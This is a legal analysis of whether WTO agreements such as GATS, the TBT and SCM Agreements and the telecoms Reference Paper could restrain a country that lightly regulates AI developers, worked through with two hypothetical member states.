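# Can International Trade Law Restrain Permissive National AI Regimes?

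## What is a permissive AI regime, and what does trade law cover?

A permissive AI regime is a set of national rules that places few or no duties on those who develop or supply artificial intelligence. Such a country might let a company release a new model without testing it for dangerous abilities, or shield the company from lawsuits when the model does damage. A regulatory haven is a jurisdiction that keeps its rules light in order to attract business from stricter places. A government that regulates AI lightly may not be running a haven, because it may simply lack the staff to enforce anything or believe that heavy rules do more harm than good. Governments seldom admit to using light rules to attract business, so outsiders usually have to infer it.

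Companies, for their part, can engage in regulatory arbitrage, which means moving an activity to a jurisdiction because its rules are lighter. Shipowners have done this for decades by registering vessels in countries with few requirements. The worry is that AI developers could do the same. Training a large model takes chips, electricity and a fairly small number of skilled people, which a developer could assemble in many countries, and the finished model is a computer file that costs almost nothing to send abroad. A developer could therefore move to the jurisdiction with the lightest rules, skip the tests, escape liability and still sell to the rest of the world. Stricter countries would take on the risk without getting the industry, and some might loosen their own rules to win it back. But developers also care about investors, customers and the data centres they already own, and how much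 the rules matter compared with these is an empirical question.

Trade law is relevant because the developer must sell across borders to profit from the move. The World Trade Organization (WTO), which opened in 1995 and has more than 160 members, administers the treaties that limit how governments may treat one another's goods and services. No known WTO ruling concerns a permissive AI regime, so how the treaties apply to one must be inferred from their texts and from disputes over other goods, such as asbestos, bananas and seal products.

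### Country P and Country S

Take two imaginary WTO members. Country P exempts AI developers from safety testing and from liability for the damage their models cause. Country S requires a safety test before anyone may supply a model on its territory, and it holds developers liable. A developer trains a model in P and sells it in S through three channels:

- an online interface, where customers in S send text or data, the developer's computers in P run the model, and the answer comes back;
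- downloadable weights, the file of numbers that training produces, which lets customers run the model on their own computers;
- physical products, such as a car or a household robot, with the model inside.

The same model, with the same missing test, sits behind all three. Different treaties apply to them all the same.

### The five agreements

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) covers goods. Under it, each member lists the highest tariff it may charge on a given product. If S has capped its tariff on cars at 10 percent, it cannot charge 25 percent on cars from P just because it disapproves of P's AI laws. GATT also forbids most import bans and quotas.

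The General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) plays a similar role for services, with obligations that vary from country to country. Its preamble, in the WTO's *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization*, recognises members' right to regulate services and introduce new regulations.

The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT) deals with technical regulations, which are compulsory rules about the characteristics of goods, such as crash standards for cars. Members may adopt them for safety and other legitimate aims, but the regulations may not restrict trade more than those aims require.

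The Agreement on Subsidies and Countervailing Measures (SCM) limits government support for producers of goods. It applies only when a government makes a financial contribution, either by transferring money, goods or services or by forgoing revenue. eTrade for all's *Why AI is the new frontier global trade must learn to cross* notes that these rules cover the semiconductors used in AI but do not fully cover the AI service itself. For services, GATS Article XV commits WTO members only to negotiate about subsidies and to give "sympathetic consideration" to a member that asks for talks.

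The Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights (TRIPS) sets minimum standards, which are treaty rules that oblige a country to protect something, here patents, copyright and other intellectual property. Every member must, for example, protect computer programs as it protects literary works. The other four agreements, by contrast, mostly limit government measures that affect trade.

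### Equal treatment and likeness

The agreements on goods and services contain two duties of equal treatment. Most-favoured-nation treatment is the duty to treat all WTO members' like goods or services equally well. Japan's trade ministry, METI, summarises the GATT version as requiring that the best treatment a member gives to any country's products go "immediately and unconditionally" to like products from all other members. If S waives its safety test for models from a friendly neighbour, P can ask for the same waiver. National treatment is the duty to treat foreign goods or services no worse than like domestic ones, so S cannot test P's models and exempt its own. Both duties concern how one government treats different suppliers, not how its laws differ from another country's.

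A law that treats domestic and foreign suppliers identically on paper can still breach national treatment under GATS Article XVII if it changes the conditions of competition in favour of domestic suppliers. Suppose S requires every developer, domestic or foreign, to run its safety test on computers located in S. P's developer may have to rent a second data centre to comply, so P could argue that the rule breaches Article XVII. P could not make that argument about disadvantages that come simply from being foreign, such as customers' unfamiliarity with the brand, because a footnote in the WTO text excludes them.

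The equal-treatment duties apply only to products or services that are "like" each other, meaning that they compete closely enough. For goods, panels look at physical properties, end uses, consumers' tastes and tariff classification. In the leading case, *EC – Asbestos* (2001), Canada challenged a French ban on asbestos. The Appellate Body, the WTO's appeal court, held that a health risk belongs in the comparison, and it overturned a finding that asbestos fibres were like the safer fibres that replaced them.

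S would want to argue similarly that an untested model is riskier than a tested one, so the two are not alike. But the cancer risk of asbestos came from the fibre itself, whereas an untested model may be identical to a tested one except that nobody has checked it. S could still argue that buyers treat the two differently, since a hospital may refuse to consider an untested model. P would answer that both models do the same jobs for the same customers.

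The closest precedent for services is *Argentina – Financial Services* (2016), in which Panama complained that Argentina put heavier burdens on service suppliers from countries that did not share tax information. The panel treated the two groups of suppliers as "like" because the distinction between them was tied to origin. The Appellate Body reversed that finding because a panel may presume likeness only when a measure distinguishes by origin alone. By analogy, if S singled out developers from countries without safety testing, P could not rely on the presumption. It would have to prove that its AI competes with S's, and no panel has yet compared two AI systems.

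### Services: promises sector by sector

National treatment is automatic for goods, but for services it applies only in the sectors that a member has entered in its schedule, subject to any limits it wrote there. The same is true of market access. A market access commitment in GATS opens a sector and rules out caps on the number of suppliers or the volume of business, among other restrictions. Most-favoured-nation treatment applies in every service sector, apart from exemptions that members listed in advance. According to the WTO's *The General Agreement on Trade in Services* (2013), members have generally drawn up their schedules from a list of 12 sectors, which are divided into some 160 smaller ones, and artificial intelligence is not among the 12.

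Members also make their promises separately for four ways of supplying a service, which trade lawyers call modes:

| Mode | How the developer in P would use it |
|---|---|
| 1. Cross-border supply | Customers in S use a model that runs in P |
| 2. Consumption abroad | Residents of S travel to P and use the model there |
| 3. Commercial presence | The developer opens a subsidiary in S |
| 4. Presence of natural persons | The developer sends an engineer to S |

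The first mode, cross-border supply, matters most for AI because it is how an online AI interface reaches users abroad. When governments wrote their schedules in the early 1990s, negotiators considered this mode unimportant for most services, according to *Data-Driven Platform as Service*, and about 30 percent of all members' market access commitments for it carry no limitations. Some governments therefore opened this route almost without noticing, while many developing countries promised relatively little on cross-border services. Whether S may keep out P's interface could depend on what S wrote in its schedule thirty years ago.

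### Which agreement catches which sale

The online interface is the clearest of the three channels. The developer supplies a service from P to a customer in S, so GATS governs the sale, normally under the first mode. Soprana, in a thesis on AI governance and trade law, concludes that an AI-specific policy falls under GATS whenever it affects trade in services, and that how the service is classified influences how strongly GATS constrains the policy.

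Classifying AI services is difficult because each service should fall into only one category, but a general-purpose model can tutor a child, translate a contract and write software through the same interface. If S has opened computer services but not education, P will call the tutoring a computer service and S will call it teaching. The age of the schedules is less of an obstacle, because a general entry for computer services could cover AI under the reasoning in *China – Publications and Audiovisual Products* (2009). In that case, the Appellate Body read a Chinese commitment on distributing sound recordings to include electronic distribution, although China objected that it had promised only physical distribution.

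Downloadable weights are the hardest case. If the developer mailed them to S on a hard drive, the drive would be a good and would go through customs. WTO members disagree about how to classify the same file when it arrives over the internet. *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy* (Jose 2026) traces the dispute to 1998, when members first pledged not to charge customs duties on "electronic transmissions" but did not define the term. In 2018, Indonesia created a zero-rate tariff heading for software and other digital goods that arrive electronically, and has since promised the United States to remove it. The European Union has long held that transmissions can include services, which are not subject to customs duties. Other governments think that sorting transmissions into goods, services or intellectual property is unlikely to work well.

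The pledge lapsed in March 2026, after ministers failed to agree on how long to renew it. The WTO's General Council again took no decision on it in October, according to Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*. A group of 67 members has written permanent duty-free treatment into an agreement on electronic commerce, but Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is ‘overloaded’* (2026) describes the proposal to bring that agreement into the WTO system as blocked. Even if the proposal succeeded, it would settle the question of duties but not how trade law classifies a download.

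If weights are goods, S owes them national treatment automatically, and the TBT Agreement can apply to S's safety test. If they are services, S owes national treatment only where it has listed the relevant sector. P would therefore probably argue that weights are goods, and S that they are services. *Generative AI in Cross-Border Trade*, an article in the *Journal of World Trade*, describes classification as a strategic choice for this reason, and argues that calling generative AI "goods" across the board is untenable. If a panel agreed, S would have more freedom.

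The law is clearer for physical products, since a car is a good whatever software runs inside it. GATT applies, and so does the TBT Agreement if S's rule lays down characteristics that the car must have, such as stopping for pedestrians. Many AI safety duties instead govern how a developer trains or tests a model before building it into a product. These are rules on production methods, and *What is a Technical Regulation in the TBT Agreement*, which examines the *EC – Seal Products* dispute, treats it as unsettled how far such rules count as technical regulations.

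The car may also depend on a service, for instance if it uses the developer's computers in P while driving. IISD's *International Trade and Artificial Intelligence* predicts that the distinction between goods and services will matter more as AI enters cars and robots. However, the Appellate Body held in *EC – Bananas III* (1997) that a single measure can fall under both GATT and GATS when it involves a service that accompanies a good, so S might have to satisfy both agreements.

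The law that applies to S's test depends on the channel. For a car, the TBT Agreement may require that the test restrict trade no more than necessary. For the interface, the nearest equivalent is GATS Article VI, which is much weaker. It applies only in listed sectors, and its interim rule makes a technical standard unlawful only if the standard undercuts a commitment, fails criteria such as objectivity and necessity, and could not reasonably have been expected when the country made the commitment. *AI, Job Displacement, and the WTO* argues that GATT, GATS and the SCM Agreement all fail to account for AI. That seems too strong for cars and interfaces, where it is fairly clear which treaty applies, but it is about right for weights.

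### Two ways trade law could act

WTO law could restrain P in two ways. S could complain that P's exemptions break a WTO obligation, hoping to make P tighten its rules, but it would have to identify a duty that P has broken. Alternatively, S could leave P's law alone and refuse P's AI. P would then be the one to complain, and S would have to justify its refusal. S could argue that tested and untested models are not "like", or invoke the general exceptions, which excuse otherwise unlawful trade restrictions for aims such as public morals, health or safety. *Disciplining Artificial Intelligence Policies* compares WTO law to a sword and a shield, which fits S's two possible positions as complainant and respondent.

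Using trade law to make P introduce safety testing would protect more people than using it to defend S's refusal to import P's model. Testing would benefit everyone who uses the model, including P's own residents and people in countries too small to bargain with the developer. A refusal protects only S's market. If a criminal in a third country used P's untested model to break into the computers of S's hospitals, S would have no import to refuse.

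## Does any WTO rule require a country to regulate AI?

Country S could bring a WTO complaint about Country P's failure to regulate its AI developers, because the Appellate Body held in *US – Corrosion-Resistant Steel Sunset Review* (2003) that a complaint can target a government's omissions as well as its acts. But an omission is unlawful only if the government had a duty to act, and the agreements on goods and services contain very few such duties. They mostly limit how strictly a government may regulate.

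### Goods

If S's safety test for the car with P's model inside counts as a technical regulation, Article 2.2 of the WTO's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* requires that it restrict trade no more than necessary to meet a legitimate objective, such as human safety, taking account of the risks of not meeting that objective. P could object that S would be just as safe if carmakers ran the test themselves and published the results, and a panel would compare the two arrangements. S could not use the same article against P, because P has no test that could keep imported cars out.

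Under Article 2.4, a country that writes a technical regulation must base it on the relevant international standard, unless that standard would be ineffective or inappropriate for its aims. In *EC – Sardines* (2002), Peru used this article to defeat a strict EU rule. The EU had reserved the name "sardines" for a single species, while the international standard let other species, including one that Peru exported, use the name with a qualifier, such as "Pacific sardines". If an international body agreed on a mild test for AI in cars, P could challenge S's stricter test in the same way, but it would have to prove that the mild test achieved S's aims.

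A strict international standard probably could not force P to start testing. Article 2.4 opens with the words "Where technical regulations are required", and S might argue that dangerous AI requires one. That argument is weak because the agreement contains no criteria for when a regulation is required, and the natural reading is that each country decides. P would be more open to challenge if it had a lax test than if it had none, since S could then claim that the test was not based on the standard. P could reply that the standard did not suit its more modest aims, or it could repeal the test.

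Under Article 2.5, if S's test serves an objective named in Article 2.2 and follows an international standard, a panel will presume that the test is not an unnecessary obstacle to trade, unless P proves otherwise. The same article lets P demand that S justify its test if the test may significantly affect P's trade, but S has no matching right to demand that P justify having no test.

The agreement's preamble recognises every country's freedom to protect health and the environment "at the levels it considers appropriate". P can quote this to defend a low level of protection, just as S would quote it to defend a high one. The preamble also mentions measures to ensure the quality of a country's exports, so P would be free to test the models it sends abroad, but nothing obliges it to. UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, describes the agreement's purposes as preventing unnecessary obstacles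 to trade while leaving governments enough discretion to protect the public. Those purposes do not include making governments use that discretion.

### Services

S would do no better with the online interface. Article VI of the WTO's *General Agreement on Trade in Services* (GATS) covers domestic regulation, and its interim rule on technical standards can only be used to strike standards down. The article also requires members to negotiate further rules, partly to ensure that licensing and technical standards are no more burdensome than needed to ensure the quality of the service.

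Article VI does contain some duties to act. Governments must give foreign suppliers a tribunal or similar procedure for contesting official decisions. In the sectors they have opened, they must also administer their rules impartially and decide on licence applications within a reasonable time. These duties protect companies from officials, but they don't help a patient in S whom P's medical chatbot has misdiagnosed. The duty to decide on licence applications also has no effect where a government requires no licence.

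Few GATS obligations apply to every measure affecting services. UNCTAD singles out most-favoured-nation treatment and transparency, and P can satisfy both by publishing its exemptions and offering them to developers from all WTO members. If P had promised national treatment in the relevant sector but shielded only its own companies from liability, leaving developers from S open to lawsuits, S would have a strong discrimination claim. But P could comply by extending the shield to everyone, which would leave its rules looser than before.

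GATS requires governments to control private companies in one situation. Under Article VIII, a government must ensure that a monopoly supplier complies with the country's most-favoured-nation duty and specific commitments. For most other conduct that restrains competition, Article IX requires a government only to consult and share information when another member asks.

### The telecommunications exception

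Outside intellectual property, where TRIPS sets minimum standards, the clearest WTO duty to regulate concerns telephone networks. When governments opened their telecommunications markets in the 1990s, many of those markets had a dominant company, often a former state monopoly, that owned the lines new competitors needed. That company could keep rivals out by refusing to connect their calls, so negotiators drew up the Reference Paper, a short list of regulatory principles.

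The WTO's *Negotiating Group on Basic Telecommunications* (1996) requires a government that signs up to maintain "appropriate measures" to prevent a major supplier from engaging in anti-competitive practices. A major supplier is a company that can materially affect prices or supply because it controls essential facilities or because of its position in the market. The practices include anti-competitive cross-subsidies, misuse of information obtained from competitors, and failure to share technical information that rivals need. A major supplier must also connect rivals at rates that reflect costs.

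The Reference Paper binds only governments that wrote it into their GATS schedules. By 1998, some 63 of the 69 governments in the telecommunications deal had done so in whole or in part, according to the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. *The Mexico — Telecoms Case* (López Linaldi, 2009) lists India and Pakistan among the countries that accepted the Reference Paper, and Bangladesh as one that made telecommunications commitments but did not accept it.

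Mexico had accepted it, and the United States brought a complaint in 2000. Under Mexican rules, the operator with the most outgoing calls on an international route negotiated the price that foreign companies paid to have their calls delivered in Mexico. On the American routes, that operator was Telmex, the former monopoly, and every other Mexican operator had to charge the same price. The rules also divided incoming calls in proportion to each operator's outgoing traffic, so no operator could win more of them by undercutting Telmex. The United States estimated that the price averaged about 2.5 times the cost. Mexico declined the panel's invitation to submit its own figures.

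The panel ruled in 2004 that the price did not reflect costs and that Mexico had failed to prevent anti-competitive practices, since its rules required operators to behave much like a cartel. The panel rejected Mexico's argument that conduct required by its own law could not be anti-competitive, reasoning that commitments of this kind were "designed to limit the regulatory powers of WTO members".

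That finding is less useful to S than it appears, because Mexico had written the offending rules itself. Another finding is closer to P's situation, because Mexico broke WTO law by failing to regulate. A separate GATS annex on telecommunications required Mexico to give foreign companies established there access to private leased lines. The WTO's one-page summary of the case, *Mexico – Telecoms* (2021), records that Mexico breached this duty because it had taken no steps, such as issuing a law or regulation, to ensure that access.

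Mexico also changed its rules. In a letter that the WTO circulated in June 2004, the Mexican government rejected the panel's interpretation but agreed not to appeal. It published new regulations in August 2005, and according to USTR's *Measures Affecting Telecommunications Services*, the United States was satisfied with the changes. The same page says the United States lost its claim about cross-border services from companies without their own networks, because Mexico had made no commitment on those services.

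The economist Damien Neven and the trade lawyer Petros Mavroidis criticise the panel's reasoning in *Mexico – Measures Affecting Telecommunications Services*. They note that none of the three practices listed in the Reference Paper is a cartel, and that GATS Article IX provides only for consultations about such conduct. In their view, the panel added cartels to a text from which the negotiators had deliberately omitted them. They add that the panel drew support from the Havana Charter, a 1948 trade treaty that never entered into force, and from non-binding OECD documents. *Clarifying the meaning of WTO telecommunications obligations*, an article by a participant in the negotiations, responds to the panel's critics.

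The panel has the stronger textual argument, because the paper says that anti-competitive practices "shall include in particular" the three examples, which implies there are others. Even Neven and Mavroidis accept that a practice can breach the paper when national law requires it. Their warning that panels should not invent obligations still matters for AI, where a government would have far more room to dispute what an "appropriate measure" is.

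### What an AI equivalent would need

An AI reference paper would first have to define which developers it covers. It could do so by the computing power used to train a model, or by the model's abilities. Market power would be a poor criterion, since a small company can release a dangerous model. The paper would then need to set specific duties for governments, such as requiring tests for dangerous abilities before release, making developers report serious incidents, and setting up a regulator independent of the industry.

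The duties would also have to cover exports. The telecommunications paper helps foreign companies operate in the signatory's market, and Neven and Mavroidis argue that it should not apply to services that Mexico sells to foreign operators. S is instead worried about harm from models that P's developers supply abroad. If negotiators copied the telecommunications text and replaced "telephone" with "AI", P might have to protect foreign AI companies in its market but not hospitals in S. Members would also need to make a parallel promise for goods, in case a panel decided that downloadable weights are goods.

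A group of countries could start without the whole membership, because GATS Article XVIII lets members add commitments to their own schedules. This is how the Reference Paper became binding, and some members recently did the same for rules on authorising service suppliers. WTO Plurilaterals' *Services Domestic Regulation* explains that those rules could not become a multilateral treaty because not all members supported them.

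But the duties would bind P only if it signed. A regulatory haven profits from its light rules and has little reason to give them up. S would struggle to persuade P to sign by offering better access to its services market, because most-favoured-nation treatment normally entitles P to any access that S gives the signatories. If P did sign, a developer could move again, to a country that had not.

An agreement would therefore need to include the main AI producers and any country with enough chips and electricity to replace them. *Trading with Intelligence*, a report WTO staff first published in 2024, names China and the United States as the leaders in AI research and development. An agreement without those two countries would leave out most of the most capable models.

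### The failed labour clause

Governments have tried to write minimum standards for workers into WTO law, an idea older than the WTO itself. The Havana Charter would have obliged its members to act against unfair labour conditions, especially in export industries. After the charter failed, GATT kept only a clause that allows countries to refuse the products of prison labour but does not require anyone to stop using it.

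In the 1990s, the United States and France, among others, pressed for a "social clause" that would link trade to core labour rights. Supporters argued that countries which suppressed unions or tolerated forced labour gave their exporters an unfair advantage and put pressure on standards elsewhere. They said they wanted to protect basic rights, not to equalise wages. They wanted the WTO to enforce the clause because it could authorise trade retaliation, while the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN's labour agency, relied mostly on investigation and criticism.

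Many developing countries, including India, Malaysia and Egypt, saw protectionism behind the proposal. Cheap labour was their main advantage in trade, and they expected rich countries to use labour rights as an excuse to shut out their goods. Sanctions could also eliminate export jobs that were often better than workers' alternatives. Opponents argued that growth would raise labour standards over time and that the subject belonged to the ILO. Some rich countries, including Britain, sided with them.

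The opponents won at the WTO's first ministerial conference, in Singapore in December 1996. In their declaration, ministers renewed their commitment to core labour standards but named the ILO as the body responsible for them. They rejected the use of labour standards for protectionist purposes and agreed that the comparative advantage of low-wage countries "must in no way be put into question". Supporters had more success in other trade agreements, many of which now have labour chapters.

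P could make much the same case for its AI rules. It might argue that light regulation is the one advantage a small country has over rivals with more money and talent, and that only large companies in rich countries can afford S's tests. S has a better answer than the supporters of the labour clause had. P's untested model can hurt people in S, whereas abuses in a factory mostly hurt the people who work there, so S is not simply interfering in P's domestic affairs. Protectionism would still be a worry, since S could design a test that its own developers find easy to pass. Members would also find it harder to refer the problem to another body, because AI has no counterpart to the ILO, which has near-universal membership and decades of conventions.

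### Fragmented rules or lax ones?

The WTO's reports on AI treat differences between national rules as the main regulatory problem for trade. *Trading with Intelligence* cites a comparison of eleven AI rulebooks from seven jurisdictions, which found that governments' priorities differed and that even governments with the same priorities imposed different requirements. It warns that this fragmentation raises costs, particularly for small companies, and cites an estimate that splitting the world's data-flow rules along geopolitical lines would reduce real GDP by more than 1 percent. *World Trade Report 2025* also calls for cooperation to prevent fragmentation.

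*Trading with Intelligence* discusses "negative international spillovers", a phrase that could easily describe the damage P's models do in S. But its summary gives as examples the WTO rules against discrimination, restrictive investment measures, needlessly burdensome technical regulations and harmful subsidies. The list does not include harm from a country that regulates too little.

Fragmentation and laxity need different remedies. If every country copied P's exemptions, the rules would no longer be fragmented, but nobody would have to test anything. Copying S's test instead would reduce both problems, but an organisation that worries only about fragmentation has no particular reason to prefer that outcome.

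*Trading with Intelligence*, a report by the WTO's staff, argues that regulation can promote trade by giving buyers confidence in AI products. It cites a study by the OECD and the WTO that found that abolishing data-flow rules everywhere would make trade cheaper but would damage trust so much that GDP would fall. The report also concludes that national laws do not adequately protect consumers who buy from abroad. But it does not propose that the WTO require its members to regulate AI.

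In an opinion piece in the same volume, Shin-yi Peng, a law professor at Taiwan's National Tsing Hua University, goes further. She calls for WTO competition rules to address abuses of market power by large AI companies, and for the revival of the WTO's working group on trade and competition. Such rules could extend the Reference Paper's approach to AI, but they would cover market power, not safety testing.

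## Can light AI regulation be challenged as a subsidy?

Suppose Country P's exemption saves a developer 40 million dollars a year in testing costs. The developer puts its model into household robots and sells 100,000 of them a year at 10,000 dollars each, so it saves 400 dollars a robot, or 4 percent of the price. A robot maker in Country S that pays for its own tests might see little difference between P's exemption and a 40-million-dollar cheque from P's treasury.

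If the exemption were a subsidy under the SCM Agreement, S could offset it with an extra import tariff, called a countervailing duty, of up to 4 percent on the robots. S could also ask a WTO panel to rule that P must withdraw the subsidy or remove its harmful effects. Either way, S would have to show that P made a financial contribution, that the developer benefited, that the subsidy was specific to certain companies or industries, and that it harmed S's producers.

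### Financial contribution

Article 1 of the SCM Agreement contains a closed list of financial contributions. The list covers transfers of money, potential liabilities such as loan guarantees, forgone revenue that is "otherwise due", the provision of goods or services other than general infrastructure, and purchases of goods. It also covers cases in which a government has a private body do any of these things.

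P has done none of them. The developer would have paid the 40 million dollars to testing companies and engineers, so it is keeping its own money and P has given up no revenue. S could reply that the result is the same as a grant, but a WTO panel rejected that kind of argument in *US – Export Restraints* (2001).

Canada brought that case against American rules on countervailing duties. When a country restricts exports of logs, its loggers have to sell more at home, so its sawmills get cheaper wood. The United States argued that such a restriction could be "functionally equivalent" to an order to supply local buyers, and could therefore be a financial contribution through private bodies. In a report circulated in June 2001, the panel held that a government directs a private body only when it explicitly commands a specific party to carry out a specific task. Whether there is a financial contribution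 depends on what the government does, not on how companies react.

The panel gave the example of a very high tariff on imported coal. Steelmakers would buy more domestic coal, and the mines would profit, but the government would not have directed anyone to buy or sell it. If a measure's effects were enough to make it a subsidy, tariffs would be subsidies. P could make the same argument about its exemption, which lowers a developer's costs much as a low minimum wage or a permissive planning law does.

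The negotiating history also helps P. In the Uruguay Round, the talks that created the WTO, the United States proposed defining a subsidy as any government action that confers a benefit. Nearly all the other participants wanted to require a financial contribution, so that governments could not impose countervailing duties on every measure that helped a company, and the final agreement included that requirement.

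*US – Export Restraints* does not settle P's case, because the panel ruled only on export restraints as Canada had defined them. In a 2005 dispute over Korean memory chips, the Appellate Body also thought "command" was too narrow a definition of direction. But it added that direction cannot be a mere by-product of regulation, and METI describes the clause on private bodies as a way to stop governments from using companies as a "proxy" for granting subsidies, which P is not doing. Article 1 separately covers income or price support, but in *China – GOES* (2012) a panel limited price support to government action designed to fix a price, which excludes measures that merely happen to affect prices.

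P's other exemption, from liability, probably doesn't count as a subsidy either, for similar reasons. If P promised to compensate people whom a model injured, S would have a good argument that this was a subsidy, because the promise would resemble a loan guarantee. But P has only stopped victims from suing, so they bear the loss instead of P's treasury.

Subsidy law can therefore be harder on a government that pays for safety than on one that ignores it. If S ran a public laboratory that tested its own developers' models for free, it would be providing a service worth 40 million dollars, and P could call that a financial contribution. Until the end of 1999, Article 8 of the SCM Agreement protected some subsidies from challenge, including limited aid for adapting existing factories to new environmental rules. African members want to bring such categories back. *Into the Void* (Naidu, 2026),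 written for the South Centre, a policy organisation of developing countries, describes this as the most precise proposal those countries have made on the subject. A revived Article 8 could protect public funding for AI safety tests if members wrote it broadly enough.

### Benefit, specificity and adverse effects

If a panel accepted that P had made a financial contribution, S would still have to prove the rest of its case. Showing a benefit would be the easiest part, although S would have to prove the amount. If the developer's customers would have insisted on 15 million dollars' worth of tests anyway, the developer would have saved only 25 million, and the duty could not exceed 2.5 percent.

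Specificity is harder to show. The exemption names AI developers, which makes it look specific, but if P requires no safety tests for any software, AI developers get no special treatment. S would have a better case if P required manufacturers of medicines, cars and toys to test their products and exempted only AI. P would answer that every country has different rules for different products. It might add that banks, carmakers and hospitals train models too, so the exemption helps much of the economy rather than one industry.

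S must also show adverse effects. For a countervailing duty, the subsidised imports must have injured S's own industry, so S cannot impose one if nobody there makes household robots. In a WTO complaint, S could also rely on lost sales or price undercutting in other countries. Harm to users, such as injuries to children in S, would not count as an adverse effect under the SCM Agreement, and a 4 percent duty would make the robots more expensive without making them safer.

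The economic reasoning behind the rules also focuses on producers. Janow and Staiger, in *US – Export Restraints*, a study of the Canadian case, argue that in standard economic models a foreign export subsidy harms an importing country's government only if that government worries about domestic producers and has no tariff or other policy to respond with. Otherwise, the country gets cheaper goods. This reasoning does not account for the danger that the goods are cheap because nobody tested them.

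The SCM Agreement prohibits subsidies that depend on exporting or on using domestic goods, so a complainant need not show that they are specific or cause adverse effects. P might exempt only the models that a developer sells abroad from testing. That policy would be alarming, but S would still have to show a financial contribution to prove that it was a prohibited export subsidy.

### Computing power, tax breaks and public data

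P would be much more exposed to a subsidy challenge if it also gave its developers public resources. If a state-owned data centre rented chips to them at half the market price, P would be providing a service, the discount would be the benefit, and S could concentrate on proving specificity and adverse effects.

Tax breaks can also count as subsidies, as the Appellate Body held in *US – FSC* (2000). American law exempted part of the income that companies earned from exports through foreign subsidiaries known as foreign sales corporations. The European Communities complained, and the Appellate Body had to decide whether the United States had forgone revenue that was "otherwise due". It reasoned that a government could in theory tax everything, so the comparison has to be with the country's own tax rules. The United States would have taxed the income without the exemption, so it had forgone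 revenue, and because the exemption depended on exporting, it was a prohibited subsidy. The United States replaced the scheme but lost again over the replacement in 2002.

On this reasoning, P makes a financial contribution if it taxes most companies' profits at 25 percent and AI developers' at 5 percent. If it taxes everyone at 5 percent, it does not, even if S's rate is 25 percent. A country that regulates everyone lightly is in much the same position as one that taxes everyone lightly.

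Whether free public data counts as a subsidy is less clear. Kelly Shang and Rachel Du argue in *Disciplining Artificial Intelligence Policies* that sharing government data with AI companies is probably an actionable subsidy, which other members can challenge if it harms them. Their main example is China's policy of sharing data between the state and commercial companies. They point out that data has economic value and that some governments sell it. In a dispute over American support for Boeing, the Appellate Body counted scientific information and rights over data as non-monetary resources that a government can provide, without deciding whether they were goods or services.

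They think a data pool built for AI developers would not be general infrastructure because so few companies would use it. Developers would benefit, they argue, because the state can collect more data than companies can obtain on the market. The subsidy would also be specific, because perhaps only the AI industry could make meaningful use of the pool. Cheaper training data might then let developers undercut foreign prices, and injured countries could put countervailing duties on AI-powered robots or vehicles.

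Shang and Du are convincing on financial contribution. A government that hands over medical records provides something of value, just as it would by handing over timber. Their case for benefit is weaker, because a panel would want a market price for comparison, and there may be no market for a whole country's medical records. In *Canada – Renewable Energy* (2013), which they cite for the benefit test, the Appellate Body could not determine whether there was a benefit, partly because the right market was hard to identify. Specificity is also doubtful, since drug companies, insurers and universities would want the same records. If P published the data for anyone to download, S's developers could use it too. Shang and Du say only that adverse effects are possible.

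Their argument does not extend to a country that merely relaxes its privacy law. Developers there can collect personal data themselves, which may be worth as much to them as a state data pool, but the government has provided nothing.

### Unpaid fines and weak protection in American law

The United States has gone further than WTO law clearly allows in treating government inaction as unfair trade. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Regulations Improving and Strengthening the Enforcement of Trade Remedies Through the Administration* (2024), which took effect in April, separately address fines that a government fails to collect and laws that give people or property weak protection.

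Under the rule on fines, the department may find a financial contribution when a company owed its government a fee, fine or penalty and did not pay, whether or not the government tried to collect. The department bases the rule on a provision in the Tariff Act of 1930 about revenue that is "otherwise due", which closely follows the SCM Agreement, and says the rule only codifies its long-standing practice. If P's law imposed a 40-million-dollar fine for releasing an untested model and P's regulator never collected it, American officials could treat the 40 million as a subsidy.

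Critics objected that a fine is not "due" until a government has imposed it, and that foreign regulators must be free to settle cases. The U.S. Department of Commerce answered that Congress had put no such limit in the statute, and that a foreign government may waive any fine but the United States may offset the waiver. It gave the example of a law that fines water polluters but leaves out carmakers. If a carmaker polluted the water, the department would count the fines that any other company would have paid.

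The carmaker example could also apply to a country that fines manufacturers for selling untested products but exempts AI. But it rests on the questionable assumption that the carmaker would have paid fines if the law had covered it. The carmaker might have stopped polluting instead, in which case the government lost no revenue. A WTO panel might also doubt that fines count as revenue under Article 1, since their purpose is to deter. And a government could avoid the problem by having no testing law, because then no one would owe a fine.

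Some industry groups wanted the department to treat weak labour, environmental, human rights and property protection as subsidies in themselves. It declined to put this into the rule on fines, but left open whether it might treat other kinds of inaction as subsidies case by case. Instead, the new rules let officials take weak protection into account when they calculate duties. In an anti-dumping case, which concerns goods that a company exports at unfairly low prices, officials may raise their estimate of the company's production costs if weak protection has made an important input artificially cheap, and this can lead to a higher duty. They may also refuse to use prices from countries with weak protection as a benchmark.

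The protections named in these rules include intellectual property but not safety testing, so an American company could argue that a foreign rival's AI was cheap because its developer had not paid for the works used in training.

Opponents accused the department of setting itself up as the "global rights police". They said it had no expertise in labour or environmental law, had not defined "weak", and was inviting other countries to do the same to American exporters. The department replied that it was measuring distorted costs and prices, which it has done for decades, and was not judging other countries' policies. That fairly describes the calculation, but officials cannot say that weak protection has distorted a cost without some idea of what adequate protection would be.

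Opponents also cited a WTO dispute in which Argentina successfully challenged European duties on its biodiesel. Argentina's export taxes had made soybeans cheap at home, and the EU had replaced the producers' actual soybean costs with higher ones. The U.S. Department of Commerce maintains that no WTO agreement obliges a country to ignore such distortions, but the biodiesel ruling is a serious obstacle to that position. The rule on fines was still in force in February 2026, according to CustomsMobile's *Certain fees, fines, and penalties*.

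### AI sold as a service

Even a clear subsidy may escape challenge if the developer sells its AI online, because the SCM Agreement covers only goods and GATS only commits members to discuss subsidies. Customs officers also could not collect a countervailing duty on a chatbot subscription, because it does not pass through a port. S might have a stronger case against downloadable weights if a panel treated them as goods, but it would still need a way to collect duty on a file.

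Online sales can also reduce the duty on physical products. Suppose the developer earns 1 billion dollars a year from robots and 4 billion from online subscriptions, and P gives it a cash grant of 40 million. If investigators spread the grant over all the developer's sales, the subsidy is 0.8 percent of their value. Under Article 11.9 of the SCM Agreement, S must drop a countervailing case when the subsidy is below 1 percent.

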